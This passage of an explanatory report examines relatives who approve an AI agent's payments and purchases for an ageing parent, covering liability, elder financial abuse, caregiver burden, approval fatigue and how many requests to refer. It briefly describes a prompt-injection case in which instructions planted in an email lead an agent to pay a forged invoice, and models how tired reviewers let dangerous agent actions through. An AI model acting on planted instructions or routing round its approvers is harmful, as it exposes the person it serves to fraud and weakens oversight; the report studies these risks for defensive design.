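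If Ruth set up the agent herself and later lost capacity, it could go on paying bills while its authority to do so became doubtful. At common law, permission to act for someone ended when that person lost capacity, which is why durable powers of attorney exist. Ruth's agreement with a software company is probably not one. Ana would be in a better position if she held a durable power of attorney and confirmed the arrangement herself.

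### Who bears the loss

If Ana approves the forged shower invoice and $18,000 goes to a fraudster, Ruth may well bear the whole loss. American law protects people much better against thieves than against those they have trusted with their accounts.

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits what a customer owes for an unauthorized transfer. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines this as a transfer that someone else starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) sets out the limits for a lost or stolen card. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss owes at most $50. After that the limit is $500, but a customer who doesn't report the problem within 60 days after the bank sends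 a statement showing it can face unlimited liability for later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented. Carelessness doesn't allow the bank to raise these limits, so Ruth would keep the same protection even if she wrote her PIN on her debit card.

She would lose that protection by giving the card to a relative. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who gives a family member access and authority to make transfers is fully liable if the relative exceeds that authority, until she tells the bank that the relative may no longer make transfers. A thief who spent $2,000 with Ruth's card could cost her $50, while a nephew who borrowed it for groceries and spent $2,000 on himself could cost her all of it.

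*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the American law firm Goodwin, applies the same reasoning to AI. It treats it as largely settled that, between customer and bank, a customer who gives an agent her login is responsible for what it does. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) is more cautious, saying that customers "may" be liable for their agents' mistakes. By contrast, Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that AI purchases could dramatically increase what banks owe. In June, Congressman Bill Foster questioned whether the law was ready for agent payments that go wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

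Goodwin's reading fits the official interpretation better when the customer knowingly gave the agent access. An attack on the agent is a harder case. Transfers count as unauthorized if the person making them got the card or login through fraud. But an attacker who plants instructions in an email doesn't need Ruth's login, because the agent already has it and makes the payment. If Ana then approves the payment, the bank has another reason to call it authorized.

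Ana can still limit the damage by acting quickly. Benton notes that a report from a third party counts as the customer's own, although the bank may ask for proof that Ana is acting for Ruth. A customer who was in the hospital gets extra time to report.

Credit cards offer more protection. Goodwin says a cardholder can dispute goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss. Ruth could therefore dispute a wrong armchair, but probably not a correct one that she no longer wants. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. It also passes on advice to give an agent a separate account with a limited balance, which would cap Ruth's loss however the law turned out.

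Ruth could also make a claim against the company that runs the agent. Goodwin considers this the unsettled part of the law. It gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching every instruction but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and make a connection. Whether the passenger authorized that ticket depends on what she said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Goodwin advises companies to record what the customer reviewed and approved. That record could help Ruth if it showed that the request left out the change in bank details, but it would help the company if the request displayed the new details and Ana tapped yes.

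The company's terms may make a successful claim worth very little. In 2025, OpenAI's general US terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For someone paying $20 a month, that is $240, or about 1.3% of an $18,000 loss. Newer products may have different terms, and courts don't always enforce such caps.

Ruth might also have a claim against Ana. The Code of Practice requires unpaid attorneys to use the care, skill and diligence they would use in decisions about their own lives. Maine requires the care that attorneys ordinarily use in similar circumstances, and both places expect more of someone who took on the role because of special skills. An honest mistake about a convincing invoice probably meets either standard, but approving it after the contractor had warned her about fake invoices might not. If Ana has no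 power of attorney and is only a name in an app, her duty to Ruth is less clear. Usually, though, neither Ana nor the bank is legally at fault, so Ruth does not recover the money.

### Blame without training or control

Once it applies, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The rule will cover a bank that uses AI to decide whether Ruth can have a loan, but not Ana, because the Act excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from its duties on users. An agent that orders groceries and pays bills also generally falls outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, even if it can empty Ruth's account.

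The exemption is reasonable, since few people would want a regulator to examine daughters before they could help their mothers. But it means that nobody has a duty under Article 26 to ensure that Ana is competent, so the company can send her requests about annuities without checking whether she knows what an annuity is.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a human operator with limited control can take the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and its maker. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which attention focused on the operators and pilots although the design of the automation had contributed. Ana has less training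 and less information than those professionals had, and a log with her name beside every approval makes her very easy to blame.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how limiting an overseer's choices affects their sense of responsibility. The researchers recruited 280 people online to watch over a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, and analysed data from 274 of them. Each time, six possible actions appeared, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

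People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Having two options was enough to remove this effect, since the groups with two, four and six options didn't differ significantly. The single-option group didn't hold the developer more responsible than the other groups did.

An approval request closely resembles the single-option condition, because the agent proposes one action and the approver can accept or reject it. But in the experiment a refusal couldn't save the drone, and participants rejected everything in only 44 of 2,800 decisions. If Ana refused a forged invoice, she would stop the payment. She might therefore feel more responsible than those participants did, though nobody has tested this with relatives.

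The experiment also measured what overseers felt, whereas Elish is concerned with whom others blame. The two could easily differ. Ana might feel that the agent had really made the decision, and so take less care, while her brother holds her entirely responsible for the missing $18,000.

### When the approver causes the harm

Ana has been honest so far, as most relatives presumably are, but an approver has some of the powers that a dishonest relative would want. Surveys suggest that financial abuse by relatives isn't rare. In the National Elder Mistreatment Study, Acierno, Hernandez and colleagues (2010) interviewed 5,777 Americans aged 60 and over, and 5.2% reported current financial abuse by a family member. In *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults*, Peterson, Burnes and colleagues (2014) found that 2.7% of 4,156 older people in New York State reported exploitation by anyone in the previous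 year. Family members were responsible in about 58% of cases. The studies used different definitions, and both relied on people who were well enough to answer a survey, so they provide little evidence about people with advanced dementia.

Complaints in England and Wales have been rising. The Office of the Public Guardian began 3,647 investigations in the year to March 2024, up from 2,849 the year before, according to its *OPG annual report and accounts 2023 to 2024*. *Investigations at OPG* (2026) reports that the office handled more than 11,000 concerns in a year, only about a third of which fell within its legal powers.

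These figures don't give a rate of abuse, because an investigation may find nothing wrong and many victims never complain. The Office of the Public Guardian received over 1.58 million power of attorney applications in the year covered by its *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026*. Abuse probably affects a small share of them, but that is still a lot of people.

An AI agent could make this kind of abuse easier. Suppose the approver is Ruth's son Paul, who is short of money. He tells the agent to repay him $400 a week for groceries and petrol. The approval step is no check on him, because he approves his own request. In a year he has taken $20,800, and every payment has a plausible label and a recorded approval.

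Paul can also gain by refusing. If he expects to inherit Ruth's savings, each week without a home-care aide leaves more for him. The Code of Practice lists unpaid care bills and keeping health or care staff away from the person among the signs that an attorney may be exploiting them. A system that looked only for suspicious payments would miss this, because the harm comes from payments Paul didn't approve.

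In the United States, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act by default bars an attorney who has the power to make gifts from using it to give the person's property to herself, unless she is the person's spouse, ancestor or descendant. Gifts within families are common and often save tax, which may explain the exception, and a child must still act in good faith. But the exception covers the people whom the New York survey most often found responsible.

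### Safeguards and what they cost

One safeguard is to notify a second person. If Ruth's daughter-in-law got a message whenever the agent paid Paul, he would have to explain the payments to her. Ruth can arrange this while she has capacity, and the Code of Practice gives the example of someone naming a person to check their accounts. The arrangement reduces Ruth's privacy, and she might not want her daughter-in-law to know what she spends at the pharmacy or the casino. The second person also needs to be independent of Paul and to get few enough messages to read them.

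Monitoring can hurt an honest relative too. CASCAIDr's *Oldham MBC criticised for failure to inform a relative about safeguarding concerns* (2026) describes a daughter in the north of England who was her mother's attorney. She said the council had investigated her conduct without telling her, kept poor records and then ignored her complaint. A family that sets up alerts should decide beforehand who will ask the approver about an odd payment, and how soon, so that the approver can explain it before anyone makes an accusation.

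The agent could also follow a simple rule and never pay the approver, but this would be unfair to relatives who buy things for the person or give up paid work to provide care. Iowa's law entitles people acting under a power of attorney to repayment of reasonable expenses and to reasonable pay unless the document provides otherwise. In England and Wales, they can claim expenses but can't pay themselves for their time unless the document allows it. It would be better to have someone else approve any payment that benefits the approver. To identify these payments, the agent would need to know about the approver's spouse, business and landlord. Otherwise, the approver could have it pay their rent.

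Regular accounts make slow theft easier to see. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) requires attorneys to keep reasonable records whatever the power of attorney provides. Maine requires records unless the power of attorney provides otherwise, but an attorney has to show them only if a court, the person who granted the power or one of a few others asks, and then has 30 days to comply. Siblings are not among those who can ask. An AI agent could produce accounts every month at almost no cost, which is an advantage over keeping paper receipts. Someone still has to compare the accounts with the bank's own statements, since a payment labeled "groceries" may have been for something else.

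Requiring two attorneys to agree is a stronger safeguard but slows decisions. In England, the document can require attorneys to act jointly on some decisions and let them act separately on others, so two people might have to approve a house sale but only one a gas bill. In Iowa, co-attorneys can act independently unless the document provides otherwise, so a family that names two children as a check on each other may find that either can act alone.

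Banks are in a good position to notice abuse, but a bank that questions every attorney burdens the honest ones. In a national survey published in 2002, 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting institutions to accept powers of attorney, and 17% reported frequent difficulty. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act therefore generally requires institutions to accept a properly notarized power, or ask for specified further proof, within seven business days. In exchange, according to an overview printed by the Maine Legislature, institutions don't have to investigate the attorney. They can still refuse if they report suspected abuse to the authorities, or know that someone else has.

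Official investigations usually come too late to prevent the first losses. The Office of the Public Guardian aims to finish them within 70 working days (14 weeks), a target it missed in 2024–25. Ruth's agent would take about 560 actions in that time. The Office triages nearly all acute cases within two days, but only after someone reports them.

### Passing control as memory declines

A family also has to decide when the final say should move from Ruth to Ana. There is little research on this, and it mostly records what people expect to want. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed storyboards of possible future agents to 16 healthy older adults and to nine pairs, each a person with memory problems and a family caregiver. Most participants had lower incomes, and none was handing real control to an agent.

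The healthy participants worried that accepting an agent might make them more likely to develop dementia, but if their memory failed, they wanted immediate access to an agent that already knew them well. These wishes conflict, because the agent has to arrive before the decline to learn their habits. Powers of attorney create the same difficulty, because the best time for Ruth to appoint Ana is when Ruth least needs her, and raising the subject can feel to Ruth like a diagnosis.

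Participants who already had memory problems were more welcoming. They hoped an agent could reduce the burden they felt they were becoming, and some thought that one that knew them well might speak up for them when they no longer could. They and their caregivers also worried about its role and its access to personal information. An agent that acts as an advocate reverses the usual arrangement. If Ana refused the armchair, the agent could remind her that Ruth had asked for it on four separate days. But it could also be wrong about Ruth, or repeat a wish that came from a scammer.

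*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which older adults were open to agents but wanted to keep control. Many wanted to have full authority over whether to use a system's functions, to be able to turn it off, and to oversee what it shared with their doctors. Much of this work concerns voice assistants and health advice, so it can't show how Ruth would feel about a daughter approving her payments. But it suggests she would mind if control moved away from her without her noticing.

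Some designers would let software decide when to pass decisions to a proxy. IEEE AgeTech describes tools that give an older person a brief cognitive check-in and send decisions to a named proxy when the result falls below a threshold. This is convenient, but capacity varies with the decision and the time of day, and a single score doesn't reflect that. Enid could check her change but couldn't decide about her shares on the same day. Ruth is confused before ten in the morning, so a check-in at nine might take away a decision she could make well at two in the afternoon.

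It would be better to move control one kind of decision at a time. Ruth might keep the final say on groceries and furniture for years, while large transfers to strangers need Ana's agreement from the start because Ruth asked for that. Investments might pass to Ana when Ruth can no longer follow an explanation of them, and Ana would still ask Ruth what she wanted. Ana shouldn't decide alone when that point has come, particularly if she stands to inherit. A doctor who knows Ruth can assess whether she can make a specific decision, and Ruth should be able to challenge the result.

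Disability advocates often object that arrangements like this take choices away from people who could still make them. The objection is strong because the loss can be gradual and well meant. Ana refuses one purchase, Ruth stops suggesting others, and within a year everyone assumes Ruth can't manage money. Frequent refusals may then look like evidence that Ruth needs an approver, even though some only show that she and Ana have different tastes.

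Approval can also protect Ruth's independence. Without it, the family might take away her bank card or ask a court to appoint a guardian, and either would restrict her choices far more than a check on large transfers. This justifies requiring approval only for actions that Ruth can't judge or has asked Ana to check. For other actions, Ana could get a notice instead of a request. She could then call her mother and argue about the armchair, but she couldn't stop her from buying it.

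## What the role costs the relative

Every arrangement so far depends on Ana, who has a job and may have to keep answering requests for years. Researchers call the strain of looking after a relative "caregiver burden." Some of it, such as hours and lost pay, is easy to count. The rest is how the caregiver feels about the work, which can differ greatly between two daughters who each give ten hours a week.

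The usual measure of caregiver burden is the Zarit Burden Interview, which the psychologist Steven Zarit and colleagues introduced in 1980. The standard version has 22 questions, each answered from 0 (never) to 4 (nearly always), for a total of 0 to 88. Researchers often treat a total above 60 as severe burden. Some questions fit an approver well, such as whether caregivers feel unsure what to do about the person they care for or feel they should be doing more. None is directly about being on call, so a family that used the interview to judge an agent could miss the strain the agent is most likely to cause.

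### What relatives already do

AARP's *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America’s 63 million Family Caregivers* (2025) describes a survey of 6,858 American caregivers. Nearly a quarter gave 40 or more hours of care a week, and six in ten also had jobs. The National Alliance for Caregiving's *Caregiving in the US 2025* (2025) presents the same survey and reports that 55% did medical or nursing tasks, but only 22% had any training for them. Sixty-four percent had moderate to high emotional stress. AARP reported separately that those looking after someone aged 50 or over averaged 26 hours a week, up from 22 in 2020.

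An agent can't take over most of those hours, because it can't drive Ruth to the clinic or help her in the bath. But the paperwork is still substantial. Pew Research Center's *Family Caregiving in an Aging America* reports that, in a September 2025 survey, 42% of people caring for an aging parent regularly managed the parent's health care and 39% the finances. Among those who regularly helped a parent with such tasks, 47% of women and 30% of men said helping had harmed their emotional well-being, yet 56% of them said it had improved their relationship with the parent. If an agent took over the bills, Ruth and Ana might therefore also lose some of the phone calls in which they talk about other things.

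### What deciding does to the decider

Making decisions for someone else can harm the person who decides. Wendler and Rid (2011), in *Systematic Review*, gathered 40 studies of how deciding affected 2,854 surrogates. At least a third suffered emotionally, most often from stress, guilt and doubt about whether they had chosen correctly, according to Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate*. HealthDay reported that the harm often lasted months and sometimes years. Nine of the studies also found benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped.

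Most of those decisions were about the end of life, and some of the distress must have been grief, so there is no reason to expect a third of relatives to suffer for months over approving grocery orders. But if Ruth bled after taking the naproxen, Ana would find her own approval in the log and might well feel guilty, even though she hadn't known about the risk.

Relatives' distress eased most often when they knew which choice fitted the patient's wishes. Talking to Ruth may therefore be worthwhile for Ana even if it doesn't make her predictions more accurate.

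Trials of support for surrogates have had mixed results. In a French trial, Lautrette, Darmon and colleagues (2007) gave families of dying intensive-care patients a longer, more structured meeting with staff and a leaflet on bereavement. Ninety days later, 45% of the relatives had symptoms suggesting post-traumatic stress, compared with 69% of relatives given usual care. *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults* (Bibas, Peretz-Larochelle and colleagues, 2019) combined 13 trials of various kinds of support. According to *Care intervention on psychological outcomes among patients admitted to intensive care unit*, the combined results showed no consistent reduction in depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. One good meeting may help a family, but it would be unwise to rely on a support program to undo the harm of a badly designed role.

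Decision fatigue is the idea that making choices of any kind uses up a person's capacity to make more. It is broader than approval fatigue, and the evidence for it is weaker than the term's popularity suggests. Nursing researchers have developed a questionnaire to measure it in relatives of intensive-care patients, but those relatives are also frightened and short of sleep, so it is hard to tell how much of their fatigue comes from making decisions. In 2016, 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment on a related theory, that self-control runs down with use, and found almost no effect. Research on regret also fits Ana's situation poorly, because it usually concerns one large decision and she would make hundreds of small ones.

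### Relatives who receive glucose alerts

Remote glucose monitoring is the closest existing case of relatives receiving automated messages about someone's health. People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin, and too much can lower their blood sugar until they lose consciousness. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and sends the readings to a phone. The person can let relatives, called followers, see the readings and receive alerts when glucose is too high or too low.

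The strongest evidence is favorable. In *The use of continuous glucose monitoring with remote monitoring improves psychosocial measures* (2018), parents of children aged 2 to 12 spent three months using a glucose sensor with remote monitoring and three months using conventional blood tests, in random order. With remote monitoring, they were less afraid of low blood sugar, less stressed and less anxious, and they slept better. The trial tested the sensor and remote monitoring together, so remote monitoring may explain only part of the improvement. A caregiver interviewed for *Managing Type 1 Diabetes in Neurodiverse Children and Young People* credited both the follower app and the new devices with making it possible to sleep again.

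Diabetes devices can disrupt relatives' sleep, especially parents'. *Intermittently Scanned and Continuous Glucose Monitor Systems* includes a survey in which the devices had woken 73% of 100 parents and 59% of 74 partners. Of those woken, 54% of the parents and 12% of the partners woke at least four times a week, or about 39% of all the parents and 7% of all the partners. A likely reason is that a partner can often leave an adult with diabetes to deal with the alarm, while a parent has to get up. Ana's position is closer to the parent's, because the agent won't act until she answers.

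Frequent alarms also make people stop responding. Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, reviewed 30 studies of children with diabetes and their families. In one anonymous survey, about a quarter of parents admitted not responding to repeated alarms. Another study found that parents woke to only 37% of night alarms. Some alarms are false, for example when a child rolls onto the sensor. But these parents missed or ignored alarms even though their own child could be in danger, so caring about Ruth won't be enough to keep Ana responding to everything.

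Some relatives protect themselves by changing their alert settings. Bristol, Litchman and colleagues (2023), in *Using Continuous Glucose Monitoring and Data Sharing to Encourage Collaboration*, followed ten adults aged 60 or over and their care partners, nine of whom were spouses. The partners set their high-glucose alerts to go off at higher levels than the patients did, so that they would get fewer. This was sensible because high readings are usually less urgent than low ones. But one partner found it stressful when the readings went missing. Once Ana is used to seeing that everything is fine, she too may worry when her phone goes quiet.

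Worry can also change the care. According to *Experiences of Young People and Their Caregivers of Using Technology*, some parents deliberately kept their child's blood sugar high at bedtime, despite the long-term risks, because they feared a dangerous low in the night, until sensors let them stop. An anxious approver could similarly refuse anything that might go wrong and leave Ruth to live with the result.

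The burden falls partly on the person being watched. Polonsky and Fortmann (2021), in *Impact of Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Sharing on Quality of Life*, surveyed 302 adults who shared their glucose readings. While 94% thought sharing gave their main follower peace of mind, 23.5% felt more judged than before and about 18% said the follower now bothered them too much about the numbers. The study was run with Dexcom, which makes the sensors, and included only people who were still sharing. Those who had stopped would probably have been less enthusiastic.

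Following a relative's glucose readings doesn't suit everyone. *High anxiety and depressive symptoms in partners of type 1 diabetes persons* found clinically relevant anxiety in 43% of a sample of Brazilian partners, and anxiety was associated with the spouse's use of a sensor. The sensor isn't necessarily the cause, since people with more dangerous diabetes may be more likely to get one. One parent in *Transition and Transfer in Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood in Type 1 Diabetes* refused to use the monitoring app because, after an earlier emergency, the alarms were too stressful.

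### Less paperwork, more time on call

Suppose Ana used to spend four hours a week on Ruth's bills, refills and forms. The agent now does them, and pre-authorization cuts the requests she has to approve to ten a week. At about four minutes each, they take her 40 minutes. For a teacher with marking to do, the time saved may determine whether she can cope.

But if a request can arrive at any time between seven in the morning and ten at night, Ana is on call for 105 hours a week. Being on call can be tiring even when nothing happens. Torsvall and Åkerstedt (1988) recorded the sleep of ships' engineers and found that they slept worse on nights when an alarm might wake them, even before any alarm had gone off. The engineers were professionals looking after machinery, and nobody seems to have made the same measurement on relatives who approve an agent's actions. An agent could quite possibly lower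 Ana's hours while raising her score on the Zarit interview.

The 40 minutes also excludes the work of renewing the agent's access to the pharmacy account, finding out why a payment failed and arranging an alternative after each refusal. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Lee, Deshields and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which tools meant to support caregivers created new chores, which tended to fall on the person already doing most of the care.

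Glucose alerts are a misleading model for timing because a gas bill due in nine days can wait until morning, unlike a dangerously low reading. If all ten of Ana's requests waited for a fixed time each evening, she would still save 200 minutes, and she could forget about the agent for the rest of the day. Whoever sets the agent's timing could therefore avoid most of the on-call burden.

### How families divide the work, and what they hide

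A family could also share the requests. Lee and colleagues held three interviews over about three weeks with ten older Americans with self-reported cognitive decline, each paired with someone who helped them. The participants had lower incomes. Most helpers were friends, neighbors or spouses, and only one pair was a parent and an adult child. The researchers deliberately didn't ask how an agent might fit in, so the study describes what the pairs did without one.

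The older adults mostly coordinated their own care and chose a person for each task. A neighbor in the hallway might heat up a meal, while a friend who was already driving to the pharmacy picked up a prescription. They preferred these favors because the helper was making the trip anyway and hardly noticed the extra work. They asked neighbors, rather than their children, for help with dressing.

They also controlled who knew what. One 86-year-old woman left her front door unlocked so that neighbors could come in and help her dress, and she kept this from her son. An agent that reported everything to one approver would end this kind of privacy. Ruth might let Ana see a $2,000 transfer but not want her to know about the taxi she takes because she no longer trusts herself to drive. If each helper sees only the requests they need to answer, Ruth keeps more of that control, but nobody may notice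 when five small problems add up to a large one. Lee and colleagues saw homes where the piles on the floor had become dangerous, and none of the helpers mentioned it.

The most worrying finding is that participants skipped meals, postponed baths and canceled medical appointments to avoid being a burden. If Ruth learns that every request interrupts Ana's lessons, she may stop asking for things. The agent would then send fewer requests to Ana's phone, and it would look to Ana as if her mother needed less.

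### Response times, stand-ins and the right to stop

**Response times** should depend on how long an action can safely wait. An agent that notices a refill is due in two weeks can ask Ana that evening and still have time to ask again. It shouldn't wait until the last day, when its delay would force her to answer urgently. More than half of working caregivers are paid by the hour, according to the National Alliance for Caregiving, and many can't look at a phone during a shift. The agent shouldn't depend on a relative for anything that can't wait an hour. New chest pain, for example, calls for an ambulance whether or not Ana has seen the message.

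The family should agree in advance what Ana will do and how quickly. About 70% of the adults in Polonsky and Fortmann's survey had clearly discussed how their main follower should respond to a bad reading, and these discussions were associated with better reported outcomes. Couples who get on well may be more likely to have the discussion, which could explain the association, but having it takes very little effort.

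**Stand-ins** are already common in glucose monitoring, where 58% of the same adults had more than one follower. Approval needs more care than following because two people who receive the same request may each assume that the other has checked it, so it is better to have one person on duty at a time. If Ruth's daughter-in-law covers weekends, she needs to see what Ana refused during the week and why. Otherwise, she could approve a payment on Saturday without knowing that Ana had rejected it on Friday. The stand-in also needs her own legal authority for any action that requires it.

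**Rest periods** should be part of the schedule from the start. Almost 40% of the caregivers in AARP's survey said respite services would help them. For Ana, a rest could mean no requests at night and two weeks each summer when someone else is on duty. If nobody else is available, the agent could continue with the actions she and Ruth have already authorized and hold the others. Before Ana leaves, someone should check which held actions would harm Ruth if delayed two weeks. The apixaban refill is one, so it has to happen before Ana goes.

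The law already allows an attorney to **resign**. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an attorney can do so by notifying the person who appointed them and, if that person has lost capacity, someone else as well, such as a guardian or a successor attorney. In England and Wales, an attorney can step down with a form. If Ana were the only attorney and Ruth had named no replacement, the power would end, and once Ruth had lost capacity, somebody would have to apply to the Court of Protection. Ruth should therefore name a replacement when she appoints Ana.

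Leaving the app should be no harder than leaving the legal role. After Ana resigns, the agent should hold any action that needs her approval until someone replaces her, and tell Ruth and the family that it is doing so. The family could also ask Ana every six months whether she wants to continue, when nothing has gone wrong and saying no wouldn't look like an accusation. In AARP's survey, caregivers who felt they had no choice about becoming caregivers were significantly more likely to feel alone.

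## Deciding which actions to send, and to whom

Every approval request costs Ana some time and gives her a chance to refuse something Ruth needed. It is worth sending only if the harm she can expect to prevent is larger than those costs. For a single request:

net value = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·C − w

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is Ana's catch rate, L is the loss she avoids by refusing a harmful action, f is her wrongful refusal rate, C is the cost of a wrongful refusal, and w is the cost of her time. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) uses a similar calculation for agents' questions in general. It subtracts a penalty for using the user's attention from the agent's task score, and the penalty is larger when the answer is unlikely to be useful.

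Suppose 1% of actions are harmful and Ana catches 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers. She wrongly refuses 3% of sound actions, each wrongful refusal costs $10, and she spends a minute on each request, worth $0.33 at $20 an hour. If a harmful action would cost Ruth $400:

0.01 × 0.136 × $400 − 0.99 × 0.03 × $10 − $0.33 ≈ −$0.09

Asking Ana loses about 9 cents. Asking her breaks even when the possible loss is about $463, and gains about $54 when the possible loss is $40,000.

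Only the catch rate has been measured directly, in testers reading computer commands. The 3% is a rough proxy from ordinary use of Claude Code, where people reject that share of individual requests, presumably sometimes for good reason. The other inputs are assumptions, and changing them moves the break-even point a lot.

| Change to the example | Possible loss at which asking breaks even |
|---|---|
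| None | $463 |
| One action in 200 is harmful, not one in 100 | $930 |
| Ana spends four minutes on the request | $1,200 |
| Ana catches 5%, like testers late in a long session | $1,260 |
| Ana catches 60% and wrongly refuses 6%, like Yan's participants | $155 |

So even a weak check can be worthwhile when the possible loss is rare, large and irreversible. Being able to reverse an action can reduce L. If Ruth can return a $600 armchair for a $40 collection fee, a mistake costs her $40. L can also be far larger than the purchase price, since a few dollars' worth of naproxen could put her in the hospital.

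C also needs to be chosen carefully. With $40,000 at stake and C at $10, an approver who tossed a coin would seem to gain Ruth about $195 per request, over three times as much as Ana. This result is absurd because $10 is far too low for a decision of this size. If the $40,000 were the entry fee for an assisted-living apartment, Ruth could lose her place because of a wrongful refusal. With C at $1,000, asking Ana still gains Ruth about $24 per request, while tossing a coin loses her about $295.

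The gain from a weak check also disappears easily if it makes others careless. Without Ana, the expected loss on the $40,000 action is $400, and with her it is about $346. Suppose the company dropped one of its own checks because a human would approve the payment anyway. If that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 1.16%, a change too small for a family to notice, Ruth would be no better off than if nobody had asked Ana.

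### A reviewer who tires

The formula treats each request separately, but answering one request can leave Ana less attentive to the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, and then gets worse:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never above 1 or below 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 80% at the 35th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

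Turan, an independent researcher, applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed a human's approval or should not have run at all. An automated guard gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because the guard never sent it, or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold means the guard misses fewer dangerous actions, but the reviewer misses more.

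| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer has a capacity of 25, referring every action lets through about 12 more of the 83 dangerous actions than referring 64% of all actions. The extra referrals are mostly the actions with the lowest risk scores, and they use up attention the reviewer needed for the others.

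But Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. In the model, a fresh reviewer also makes no mistakes, though Anthropic's testers were far from perfect. So the percentages can't predict how well a real person would do. The model does show that if people tire in roughly this way, a company can make an agent less safe by asking for more approvals.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers become less careful as they review more, though it comes from professionals. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), from which Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer, mentions a single example, a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by AI agents wrote 28% fewer comments as their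 approval rates rose. Some of that drop could be sensible, because reviewers who have seen good work have less to say, but according to the paper, it is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

However, capacity may not be Ana's main problem. If she reviewed a week's 40 actions in one sitting, she would still be 70% reliable on the last one, according to Turan's curve with a capacity of 25. If she answered six a day and sleep restored her attention each night, she would never reach that capacity. The better reasons to send her fewer actions are that reviewing them takes time and interrupts her, and that few are worth refusing.

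Too many requests may also lead people to stop reviewing them altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and that 62% of users had used that mode or told the program not to ask again about running commands. These were mostly people working with code, but frustrated family members would probably use a similar option if they had one.

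The order of requests also matters. If Ana answers them in one batch each evening, the agent should put the most serious first, before she tires. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a related problem, in which several agents need information from one busy person. It proves that scoring each agent's question separately can't always produce the best order, because answering one question delays the others.

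In their model, it also helps to let an agent keep looking for an answer after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds one. Ruth's agent could ask Ana which plumber her mother used last time, then keep searching old invoices until Ana replies. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it can help an agent decide when to ask, but not whether Ana is the right person to ask.

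### What the 2026 guidance recommends

Official advice now supports having people review only some of an agent's actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber agencies from four other countries, recommends classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval before high-impact actions. It also recommends that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary, so Ruth's agent should not decide for itself that naproxen is too minor to mention.

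Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives more detailed triggers in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It suggests asking a person about high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and anything the user has chosen to check, such as purchases above a set amount. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments. Taken literally, the rule on irreversible actions would send Ana every grocery order and every reply to the clinic. Elsewhere, the framework describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, which suits Ruth much better.

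Both documents are for organizations, which can train their reviewers and replace those who do badly. IMDA says reviewers should have the expertise to evaluate the agent's actions, and warns that people who use AI to write software may be unable to judge the code. Ana has the same problem with an annuity, so a family has to consider who can judge an action as well as how much damage it could do.

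### Sorting Ruth's 40 actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. The forbidden list has to come first. Otherwise, a payment to a fraudster's account might go through because it looked like a regular bill.

The table applies this order to an invented and unusually eventful week, and divides the remaining actions between Ana and a professional.

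| Actions | Examples | Can Ruth undo it? | Possible harm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 harmless | Calendar entries, reminders, price comparisons, drafts for Ruth to read | Yes | A few dollars or a little confusion | The agent |
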